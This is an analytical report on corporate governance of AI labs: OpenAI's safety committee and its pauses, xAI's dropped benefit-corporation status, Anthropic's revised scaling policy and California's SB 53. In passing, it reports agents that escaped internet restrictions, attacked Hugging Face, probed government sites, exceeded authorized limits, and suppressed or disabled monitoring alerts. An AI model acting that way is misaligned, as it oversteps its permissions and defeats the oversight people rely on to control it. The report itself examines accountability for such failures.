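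Warnings are easier to recognize afterwards, and a company that runs thousands of tests must often see strange behavior. One OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which may explain why staff treated each one as minor. But a committee that oversees safety practices should hear about a pattern of minor incidents, because the people handling each incident are badly placed to notice the pattern.

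OpenAI said after the attack that the SSC would oversee its investigation. On 26 August it published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings. Not For Private Gain wrote its review after reading the report and the outside findings, and still did not know whether the committee had played any part in the decisions that led to the attack. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by the second week of September, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying a TechCrunch report.

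### The August pause and the release of Astra

OpenAI was then developing Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 18 August it announced that many training and evaluation jobs involving Astra would stay paused until they met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. On 1 September it classified Astra's cyber capabilities as critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework.

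*Not For Private Gain* attributes the pause and the restart to OpenAI. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The framework contained no safeguards for critical models, so OpenAI's managers had to devise a standard and then decide whether they had met it. An outside check is especially useful then, because people under pressure to resume work can convince themselves that an easier standard is enough.

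The committee could have provided that check. On a broad reading of its powers, it could have kept the training run paused. It is not publicly known whether the committee reviewed the restart. If management paused the work without being told to, it deserves credit, because the pause was costly. But if management alone decided when to resume, the public was relying on the judgement of the same company that had resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

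The committee was probably more involved in Astra's release. TechCrunch, as relayed by InternetUA, reported that the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra. This fits Kolter's reference to a "final review". If both accounts are right, in early September the committee either approved Astra's release or chose not to stop it. The committee might have had good reasons, such as strong results from tests of the new safeguards. The public does not know what evidence it saw, whether it set conditions or whether any member disagreed. Paul Christiano joined the committee the week after the release, so he had no vote on it.

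### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped work again within weeks. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had evaded a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with uses that gave them access to tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) linked the pause to incidents over the summer instead. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

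A few days later, Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. OpenAI later released other models in the series, but in November its *Safety* page still listed the older GPT-6 Astra among its latest models and did not list a GPT-6.1 version of Astra.

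The committee's power to halt releases exists for models like GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company reportedly shelved that model after its own tests, which would have left the committee with nothing to veto. The committee may still have influenced the decision, because executives who expect a refusal may withdraw a model first. OpenAI's executives may also have worried about another break-in, or about how one would look before a share offering. The decision was cautious, but it is weak evidence that the committee is an effective check, because a company with no such committee could have made the same decision.

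The September pause is harder to connect to the committee because it covered training, testing and internal use, the activities over which the committee's authority is most open to dispute. If the committee did order it, the order would be a valuable precedent for reading the committee's powers broadly. OpenAI could say in one sentence whether the committee ordered the pause, without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

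### Time, staff and independence

OpenAI, which the committee oversees, employs about 200 people to work on safety, according to coverage of Kolter's testimony that TechYes (2026) reposted. The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring. The ones it announced mainly work on grants. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads its program on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen leads its work on life sciences. WTOP News reported that in the same month the Foundation pledged $1 billion in grants over the next year and said it would recruit an executive director to oversee them. Twenty safety specialists, at a generous $1 million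 each, would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of that pledge, so lack of money does not explain the lack of such staff.

Part of the explanation may be how OpenAI's leaders see the nonprofit. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the Foundation was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization", and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objects that this ignores the Foundation's oversight role. Taylor had been asked about staff for safety research, so he may have been talking only about research.

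Reorganizations at OpenAI can also affect what the committee learns. Kolter testified that the company's safety groups included a preparedness team, which worked on the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI Report Card* states that OpenAI dissolved this team shortly before the Hugging Face incident, and that it was the fourth safety team the company had dissolved in about two years. Others can continue a dissolved team's work, and Kolter testified that this had happened with some of the research of two earlier teams. But a committee without its own staff depends on the company's teams for evidence, and each reorganization can break up a group that knew which results to worry about.

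In *Our structure*, OpenAI defends having nearly the same people on both boards as a way to "avoid fragmented governance". This has some merit, because a committee member who also sits on the company's board hears about a product months before its launch review and can raise concerns while they are still easy to fix. But she may also have voted for the product's budget and launch date, which makes it awkward to oppose the launch later.

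Commercial ties add to this difficulty. In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, would join both boards. Nubank and BNY are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among six of the ten directors then on the Foundation's board. The six include Adam D'Angelo, one of the committee's four members in 2024, whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot platform, Poe. Because Poe sells access to OpenAI's models, Quora has an interest in getting new ones promptly. This does not show that D'Angelo has ever voted on that basis, but outsiders can't easily rule it out because the committee publishes no reasons for its decisions.

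Christiano's appointment strengthens the committee's expertise. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since evaluated frontier models for the US government. He remains a senior government adviser, although the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in that role. But if the other members from 2024 still serve, the three directors who sit on both boards outnumber him and Kolter.

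In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three years, but stressed that these figures were subjective. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. His main concern is that AI systems will soon automate AI research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. Most of that could happen inside a company before it releases anything, when the committee's power to stop work is least certain.

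Christiano was encouraged that the committee's other members take these issues seriously, and he regards slowing development as one option for developers. He also wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can judge a release or a pause that way, but not yet the committee itself, because they seldom know what it asked for.

### The critics' compliance review

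Not For Private Gain's September review is the most detailed public assessment of whether OpenAI has kept its promises to the attorneys general. Its five signatories work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, two advocacy groups that oppose much of OpenAI's restructuring. They call the outcome "a major loss for the public". They finished the review before Christiano's appointment, the September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

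The review rates OpenAI on 20 conditions:

| Rating | Number | Conditions include |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation's Class N stock; the SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC's contractual approval right; meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only clause; resources for the Foundation; an independent majority on the company's board |
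| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Governance guidelines and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | The second nonprofit-only director; the annual report |

Even these critics did not find a clear breach of any condition. This is limited evidence of compliance, because "presumed compliant" often means that they had no information either way, as with the committee's unpublished approval right.

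The review's doubts about the mission-only clause rest mainly on the Hugging Face incident and others like it, but careless testing by engineers does not show that directors considered stockholders' interests. A board paper that weighed the cost of delay against the danger of continuing would be much better evidence. The incidents are still a good reason to ask for such papers, because directors of a company with repeated safety failures should be able to show how they responded.

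The criticism about resources has more factual support, but it may be directed at the wrong organization. The company broke its promise to supply engineers if it refused a request from the Foundation, but if the Foundation never made one, its own directors neglected their oversight role.

OpenAI has responded to several of the criticisms. It called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and, according to the Los Angeles Times, promised more isolated test environments and more resources for intervening when models misbehave. In August it said it would update the Preparedness Framework, which the critics consider outdated. It disputes a watchdog's claim that releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February violated California's AI safety law. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment,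 its safeguards and its monitoring.

These measures could make OpenAI safer. The outside assessors could be very useful to the committee if their findings reach it directly. But the measures mostly concern how the company manages its models. The critics also want to know when the committee learned of each incident, what it did in response and how many people work for it.

### The October 2026 deadlines

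Two conditions came due in late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI met one, the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director, by appointing Christiano on 9 September. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this "the last minute", which is a little unfair because the deadline was still seven weeks away.

The critics have a better point about the overlap between the boards. In June, OpenAI said on its website that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone, which suggested that someone would leave the company's board. Two of the Foundation's eight directors, or 25%, would then have been independent of the company's board. OpenAI instead added three people to the Foundation's board, two of whom also joined the company's. Now two of eleven are independent, or 18%, and the number of directors on both boards has risen from seven to nine.

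The other condition was OpenAI's first annual public report on its progress toward the mission. The company's *Safety* page listed nine items from 7 October to 9 November, including a community safety report and new guidance on how its models should behave, but no mission report. The page covers only some of the company's news, so the report may have appeared elsewhere. OpenAI might also argue that a report on its first year can reasonably come some weeks after that year ends.

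The report's contents matter more than a delay of a few weeks. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to cover eight topics, four of which mainly concern the committee: what counts as a safety decision, when the committee has used its authority, what resources it has, and how it learns of incidents. The group wants specific figures for staff and funding so that readers can compare one year with the next. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to include any of this.

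### How the attorneys general have responded

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the incidents. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

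On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to businesses that made no promises about their governance. But by naming the Foundation as a defendant, Bonta is trying to hold the nonprofit, which the safety committee belongs to, responsible for how OpenAI tested its models.

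He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers dangerous, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint also draws on later disclosures. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A committee that relies on the company's monitoring would miss whatever that monitoring misses.

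OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet evaluated either account.

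California still had to subpoena OpenAI about its safety incidents, even though Bonta's office could have asked about escaped agents at its quarterly meetings with the company. The office may never have asked, the answers may have been too general, or it may have wanted documents it could use in court. Delaware is not a party to the suit.

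## What happened to xAI's benefit-corporation status, and what do other developers' charters say?

xAI was a benefit corporation for at most fourteen months, and perhaps for less than six. A year after it reportedly gave up the status, journalists and its opponents in court still described it as one. The company now belongs to SpaceX, whose charter contains no safety provision.

### The record in Nevada

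Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada as X.AI Corp. on 9 March 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023) on SilverFlume, the state business portal. That record lists ordinary for-profit articles of incorporation and does not show whether they declared the company a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. The status became public in December, when The Information's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* cited a late-November filing. xAI may have had the status from the start or adopted it that autumn.

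Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups ‘Benefiting Humanity’* reported from the filing that xAI's purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment as a whole.

In August 2025 CNBC reported, citing Nevada records, that xAI had dropped its benefit-corporation status by 9 May 2024. Musk had first sued OpenAI over its pursuit of profit about ten weeks before that date. xAI did not announce the change, and Nevada's benefit-corporation statute does not require an announcement.

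Outsiders continued to assume that xAI was a public benefit corporation. OpenAI (2025) described X.AI Corp. as a Nevada public benefit corporation in its April 2025 counterclaims against Musk and xAI. In May, Fortune (2025) listed xAI and Anthropic as companies that had chosen this form, and, according to CNBC, a lawyer for Musk described xAI the same way in a court filing. The lawyer's description seems more likely to have been a mistake than an attempt to mislead, because anyone could check it against state records. But if Musk's own lawyers did not know whether xAI had a public benefit purpose, that purpose probably guided few of the company's decisions.

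### What xAI gave up

Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* requires every benefit corporation to pursue a "general public benefit", which it defines in almost the same words as the purpose Gizmodo quoted. A Nevada benefit corporation in any other industry, such as solar installation, would therefore have had the same purpose as xAI.

Nevada law allows a benefit corporation to add a specific public benefit to its articles and give that benefit priority over other interests. xAI could have named safe AI development as that benefit and told its directors to put it first. Gizmodo's account mentions only the general purpose.

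The directors had to consider how their decisions affected employees, customers, the community and the environment, as well as shareholders. Without a stated priority, they could give these interests whatever weight they thought right. For example, they had to consider the public when deciding whether to release a version of Grok, but could then release it anyway without breaching this duty.

The most useful requirement was probably the annual benefit report. A company must assess its social and environmental performance against an independent organization's standard, and its directors must state whether they think the company failed in its purpose. The company must post the report on its website. If xAI's financial year was the calendar year, its 2023 report would normally have been due by 29 April 2024, ten days before the date in CNBC's account. A 2024 report would have had to cover the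 gas turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis, which drew complaints about air pollution. But it might have contained little about dangerous capabilities, because the statute requires a standard for overall social and environmental performance, and nobody has to audit the report.

By default, only the company itself, its directors, shareholders with at least 2% of a class of stock, and holders of at least 5% of a parent company can sue to enforce these obligations. The articles can also authorize "any other person" to sue, so xAI could have given that right to an independent safety group. Gizmodo concluded that no outsider could hold xAI to its purpose, which is true unless the articles authorize one.

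Benefit-corporation status therefore never prevented xAI from releasing a model, and ending it did not lift any restriction on Grok. xAI was no longer required to consider the public or report on the results. The reports would have been only modest evidence about safety, but xAI gave outsiders little other evidence of that kind.

### The vote to leave

A Nevada benefit corporation ends its status by deleting one statement from its articles. The amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in every class and series of stock, including otherwise non-voting shares. If xAI followed the statute, holders of at least two-thirds of each class agreed to the change, and its main investors would have known about it more than a year before the public did.

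Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote as well. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020), amendments to the state's corporation law reduced this to a majority of the outstanding shares, both for becoming a PBC and for ceasing to be one. The change took effect on 16 July 2020 (Potter Anderson, *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations*, 2020). The amendments also abolished a special appraisal right that had let stockholders who opposed a conversion demand fair value for their shares from the company.

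The title of Potter Anderson's note suggests that the attraction was easier entry. Founders and investors may be more willing to try the PBC form if they know they can leave it. The drawback is that anyone who relies on a company's benefit purpose depends on whoever holds a majority of the votes. Delaware law allows a company that wants to reassure people to write a higher threshold into its certificate.

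Suppose a company has 100 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and 20 million shares that normally have no vote. A founder holds 40 million of the ordinary shares and an investor who always votes with her holds 15 million. The board, which they elected, proposes to drop the benefit purpose.

| Rule | Votes needed | Result if only the founder and investor vote in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware since July 2020 | More than 50 million ordinary shares | The change passes with 55 million |
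| Delaware before July 2020 | About 66.7 million ordinary shares | It fails by about 11.7 million |
| Nevada | About 66.7 million ordinary shares and 13.3 million of the others | It fails in both classes |

In Nevada, holders of about 6.7 million of the normally non-voting shares, who own less than 6% of the company, could block the founder even if every other ordinary shareholder supported her.

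Under Delaware's current rule, the owners of the other 45 million ordinary shares can vote against the change and then sell. They might sue if the founder had arranged a private benefit for herself, but not just because they preferred the old purpose. The holders of non-voting shares would probably have no say, since the change doesn't alter the rights attached to their shares.

In Nevada, a shareholder who opposes the company becoming a benefit corporation can require it to buy her shares at market value. The chapter gives no such right to a shareholder who opposes it giving up that status, even if she invested because of the public purpose. In both states, the people the company was supposed to benefit have no vote.

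### Could Anthropic or OpenAI do the same?

At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of the vote would be enough for stockholder approval to drop PBC status under Delaware's default rule, but the board would have to propose the amendment first. The founders choose three of the seven directors, who would need a fourth vote, so the trust's three directors could stop the change if the seventh director joined them. The trust's separate vote as the only holder of Class T stock would probably not let it block the change, because deleting the benefit purpose would not affect its power to elect directors.

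OpenAI has a stronger barrier, because amending the article of its certificate that states the public benefit requires the OpenAI Foundation's written approval. Investors and employees together own 74% of the company, far more than the majority Delaware requires by default, but they could not remove the purpose without that approval.

Anthropic would also find it harder to change its charter secretly now than xAI did in 2024. Federal securities rules require listed companies to disclose charter amendments, usually within days if they have not already described them to stockholders. OpenAI has not listed its shares, but the Foundation must notify California before it agrees to change the company's mission, which would serve some of the same purpose.

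### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI's holding company on 2 February 2026. These dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering. The prospectus treats both deals as mergers between companies under common control, because Musk controlled all three. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, any merger that ended its status would have required a two-thirds vote in every class. By CNBC's dates, xAI had removed that obstacle almost a year before the first deal.

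SpaceX confirmed on 11 June that it was selling shares to the public at $135 each (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). Four days later, its chief financial officer signed its *Restated Certificate of Formation*, the Texas equivalent of a Delaware certificate of incorporation. The certificate gives the company's purpose as "any lawful act or activity" open to a for-profit corporation. It states no public benefit, does not mention AI and gives no body authority over safety. The purpose clause predates the merger with xAI, as it also appears in SpaceX's earlier Texas filing, the *Certificate of Formation*.

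SpaceX's mission statement includes the aim "to understand the true nature of the universe". It appears in a fact sheet among the offering materials that SpaceX (2026) filed with the securities regulator. A company can be sued for misleading investors in such materials, but a fact sheet does not set rules for how directors decide whether to release a model. The prospectus also discusses AI regulation as a business risk. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that the prospectus warns investors about AI laws in the European Union, California and New York. These warnings concern what governments might do to xAI and give nobody inside the company the power to hold back a model.

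The charter is much more specific about Musk. If he is willing, he "shall serve" as chairman and chief executive. While Class B stock exists, removing him from either job or from the board requires a majority of the Class B votes. Each Class B share has ten votes, and the company may issue new ones only to Musk or to certain people and entities connected with him. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4% of all votes after the offering.

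Class B holders elect at least 51% of the directors, rounded up to a whole number. On a board of nine, they would choose five. All voting shareholders together elect the other four, and Musk has most of those votes as well.

Suppose five of the nine directors vote to delay a new version of Grok because testers think it could help someone make a pathogen, and Musk disagrees. The delay is lawful, since the board manages the company. But Musk can remove any director without giving a reason, and fill the vacancy, by signing a written consent. He doesn't need to hold a meeting or notify other shareholders in advance. He could therefore replace the directors who voted for the delay with ones who would reverse it.

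Musk might use this power well. He has warned about AI for longer than most people in the industry, and a chief executive who cannot lose his job is freer to delay a profitable product. But under SpaceX's structure, this depends on his judgement alone. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation at least give other people the role of disagreeing when necessary, though both have trouble making disagreement affect company decisions.

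Article XII would make any future change easier. Where Texas law would require more than a majority of the votes for an action, the article requires only a majority unless the charter provides otherwise. With 82.4% of the votes, Musk could meet a two-thirds requirement anyway, but the lower requirement would help him if later share sales took him below two-thirds. A shareholder could not add a safety clause to the charter if he opposed it.

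### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the smaller developers

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are conventional corporations without benefit status, and their charters contain no provision on AI safety. Their boards can still delay a model and defend the delay as good for the company over time, because a disaster would bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. That defense is weaker when the harm would fall on strangers and probably never cost the company money.

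Adding a safety clause to the charter of Alphabet or Meta would require the consent of very few people. Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, have long controlled a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder.

Some smaller developers chose the PBC form, including Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, and Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded. PBC status does not mean that either company has a safety purpose. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* allows a public benefit to be a positive effect on almost any group or interest other than the stockholders as such, and its examples range from artistic to technological effects. An AI developer could satisfy the statute by promising to advance science, which it might do while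 working fast and carelessly. Whether a company's directors have to weigh safety depends on the benefit clause in its certificate of incorporation.

Inflection also shows that even a carefully worded benefit clause binds a company's directors, not employees who leave. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection continued to exist and kept its benefit purpose, but the people who knew how to build its models now worked for a conventional corporation.

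### DeepMind's attempt to keep control from Google

A decade before OpenAI's restructuring, DeepMind's founders tried to put authority over advanced AI outside ordinary management. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine published by *The Economist*, that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement around the time of the sale. According to Hodson, the agreement gave an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Neither company published the agreement or named the board's members.

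This is more like a trigger than most of the Anthropic and OpenAI texts, because a stated event would move control from one body to another. But someone has to decide whether the event has happened. Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI, and Google would have had a large financial reason to say that a valuable system fell short of it. Without the agreement's text, outsiders cannot tell whether it left that decision to Google, DeepMind or the board.

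The agreement was also hard to enforce because Google owned DeepMind and so controlled one of the parties that might have complained about a breach. Google's promise would have been stronger if an outsider could have enforced it. OpenAI's contract on its safety committee has a similar weakness, but California's attorney general can object.

DeepMind's founders then sought more independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that they had spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure like those nonprofits use. They argued that a single company should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks that year. According to the newspaper, a review body made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work instead.

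DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power by then because they had already sold the company to Google, which was paying for its researchers and computers. They could have threatened to resign, but Google would have kept the models. Anthropic's founders created their trust while they still controlled the company. OpenAI's nonprofit already controlled the business, and two attorneys general could challenge any plan to take that control away. DeepMind's founders had neither advantage. Even if they had secured an agreement about AGI, Google would still have made the decisions about less capable systems, including one that could help someone build a weapon.

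## Do safety frameworks, state law or the White House accord supply what the charters leave out?

The closest thing to an order for an AI company to stop is in its safety framework, which the company can rewrite. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at a stated level of capability. Anthropic's framework included a commitment to pause, but the company removed it in February 2026. California can fine a large developer for not following its own published framework, but the fine is small, and OpenAI has written a separate, weaker document to comply with that law. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 has no legal force.

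### OpenAI's instruction to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, because it could be dangerous before any customer has it.

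| Category | A model is Critical if it can |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or use connected equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal |
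| AI self-improvement | Do research as a superhuman scientist would, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

In all three categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

This is written as a trigger, but OpenAI decides both whether it has been met and what happens next. Test results inform the finding that a model is Critical, but so does "holistic judgment". The internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or his designate makes the final decision. The chief executive or his designate also appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The board can reverse the decision if it learns of it in time.

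The duty to halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. OpenAI might write that specification in a week and then need a year to build the safeguards. Other passages require working safeguards during development, so the specification alone would not satisfy the whole framework. But the only sentence that requires OpenAI to halt would no longer apply.

OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which also has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. Under the framework, the duty to halt may therefore have begun and ended on the same day, but OpenAI had already paused much of the work in August, before the framework clearly required it to.

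The self-improvement threshold has a different timing problem, because it is met only after faster progress has lasted several months. If a new generation took 20 weeks in 2024, the required pace is one every four weeks. In three months at that pace, OpenAI would produce about three generations before meeting the threshold, and each would probably help to build the next. The alternative test, whether a model is a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning but is harder to measure.

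OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its safety framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, shows that OpenAI had by then introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI had apparently not published a new version of the framework by that date. The executives who decide whether a model is Critical will also decide whether the new version keeps the instruction to halt.

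### The pause that Anthropic removed

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy used AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to comply with the safety procedures.

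Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the stricter measures are recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix adds commitments that apply only when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

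Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on every developer. If it paused and others did not, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is serious, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling models, and any leading developer could make it. OpenAI's framework applies the argument more narrowly. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also admit the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

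GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a second argument, that the old policy discouraged honesty. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. There is some evidence that this mattered. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

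The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by one of the people responsible for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic's version history (2026) records smaller revisions. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

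Three more versions followed in the spring of 2026. Version 3.1 states that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it, but a company's board has that freedom anyway. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. This gives the trustees a decision to make about safety evidence, though under a policy and not under the certificate. Version 3.3, from 26 May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and was still the latest version in July.

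### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's new policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, compared with the pace from 2018 to 2024. In its October prospectus, as amended, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

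The policy does not require a pause when the threshold is met. In version 3.0, Anthropic plans to respond to this level by doing ambitious security research, logging and analyzing all critical development work, systematically examining its models' alignment, improving its attempts to break its own safeguards, and publishing Risk Reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. A developer could do all of this substantial work without slowing the training of its next model.

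The declaration fits the argument about honesty, since Anthropic acknowledged a threshold early, based on a forecast, once doing so had become less burdensome. But it was less burdensome because Anthropic had removed the consequence that would have protected the public most directly.

Anthropic chose to slow down that month. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Rivals had not agreed to wait too, so Anthropic can evidently sustain a short pause alone. The six-week delay does not show that it could pause alone for a year, which is the situation its argument about competitors concerns.

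### Do the charters or state agreements adopt these thresholds?

Incorporating a threshold into a certificate or a state agreement could make it much harder to change. Neither the benefit clause in Anthropic's certificate nor the mission-only clause in OpenAI's incorporates one. Their terms, "responsibly" and "safety and security issues," do not specify anything measurable.

The California memorandum comes closest to supplying what the charters leave out. Paragraph 11 lets OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". This reference to the thresholds arguably makes them part of OpenAI's agreement with the state.

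The argument is weak. An agreement can adopt another document's terms, but it normally has to identify the document and show that the parties meant to be bound by it. This phrase does not give the Preparedness Framework's name, version or date. It also serves the opposite purpose, since it stops OpenAI from using the thresholds as a defense against a cautious committee. Similarly, if a lease let a landlord close a staircase "even where the fire code would permit its use", the tenant could not use that clause to make the landlord comply with the code.

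A judge who accepted the argument would have to decide which version of the framework counts. The April 2025 framework was in force when OpenAI's nonprofit signed the memorandum. If that version counted permanently, OpenAI could not drop the instruction to halt without California's consent. But "applicable" more naturally means whichever thresholds are in force at a given time, which would let OpenAI change its obligation by publishing a new framework. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to notify the attorney general first.

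Anthropic's experience confirms that fixed test scores would be a poor fit for a certificate. The company says in version 3.0 that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two thresholds since the previous report. But a certificate could set the procedure for changing a threshold without stating the threshold itself, for instance by requiring an outside body's approval to lower it.

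### What California's SB 53 adds

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives some of these promises legal force. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The law's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework for far greater harms.

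As enacted in 2025, the law lets only California's attorney general sue a developer for breaking its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. If a framework forbids a release until the developer fixes a dangerous flaw, and the delay would cost $2 billion in sales, a single maximum fine for releasing anyway would equal 0.05% of those sales. A finding that the company broke the law could cost it more than the fine, by alarming customers and investors or helping other plaintiffs.

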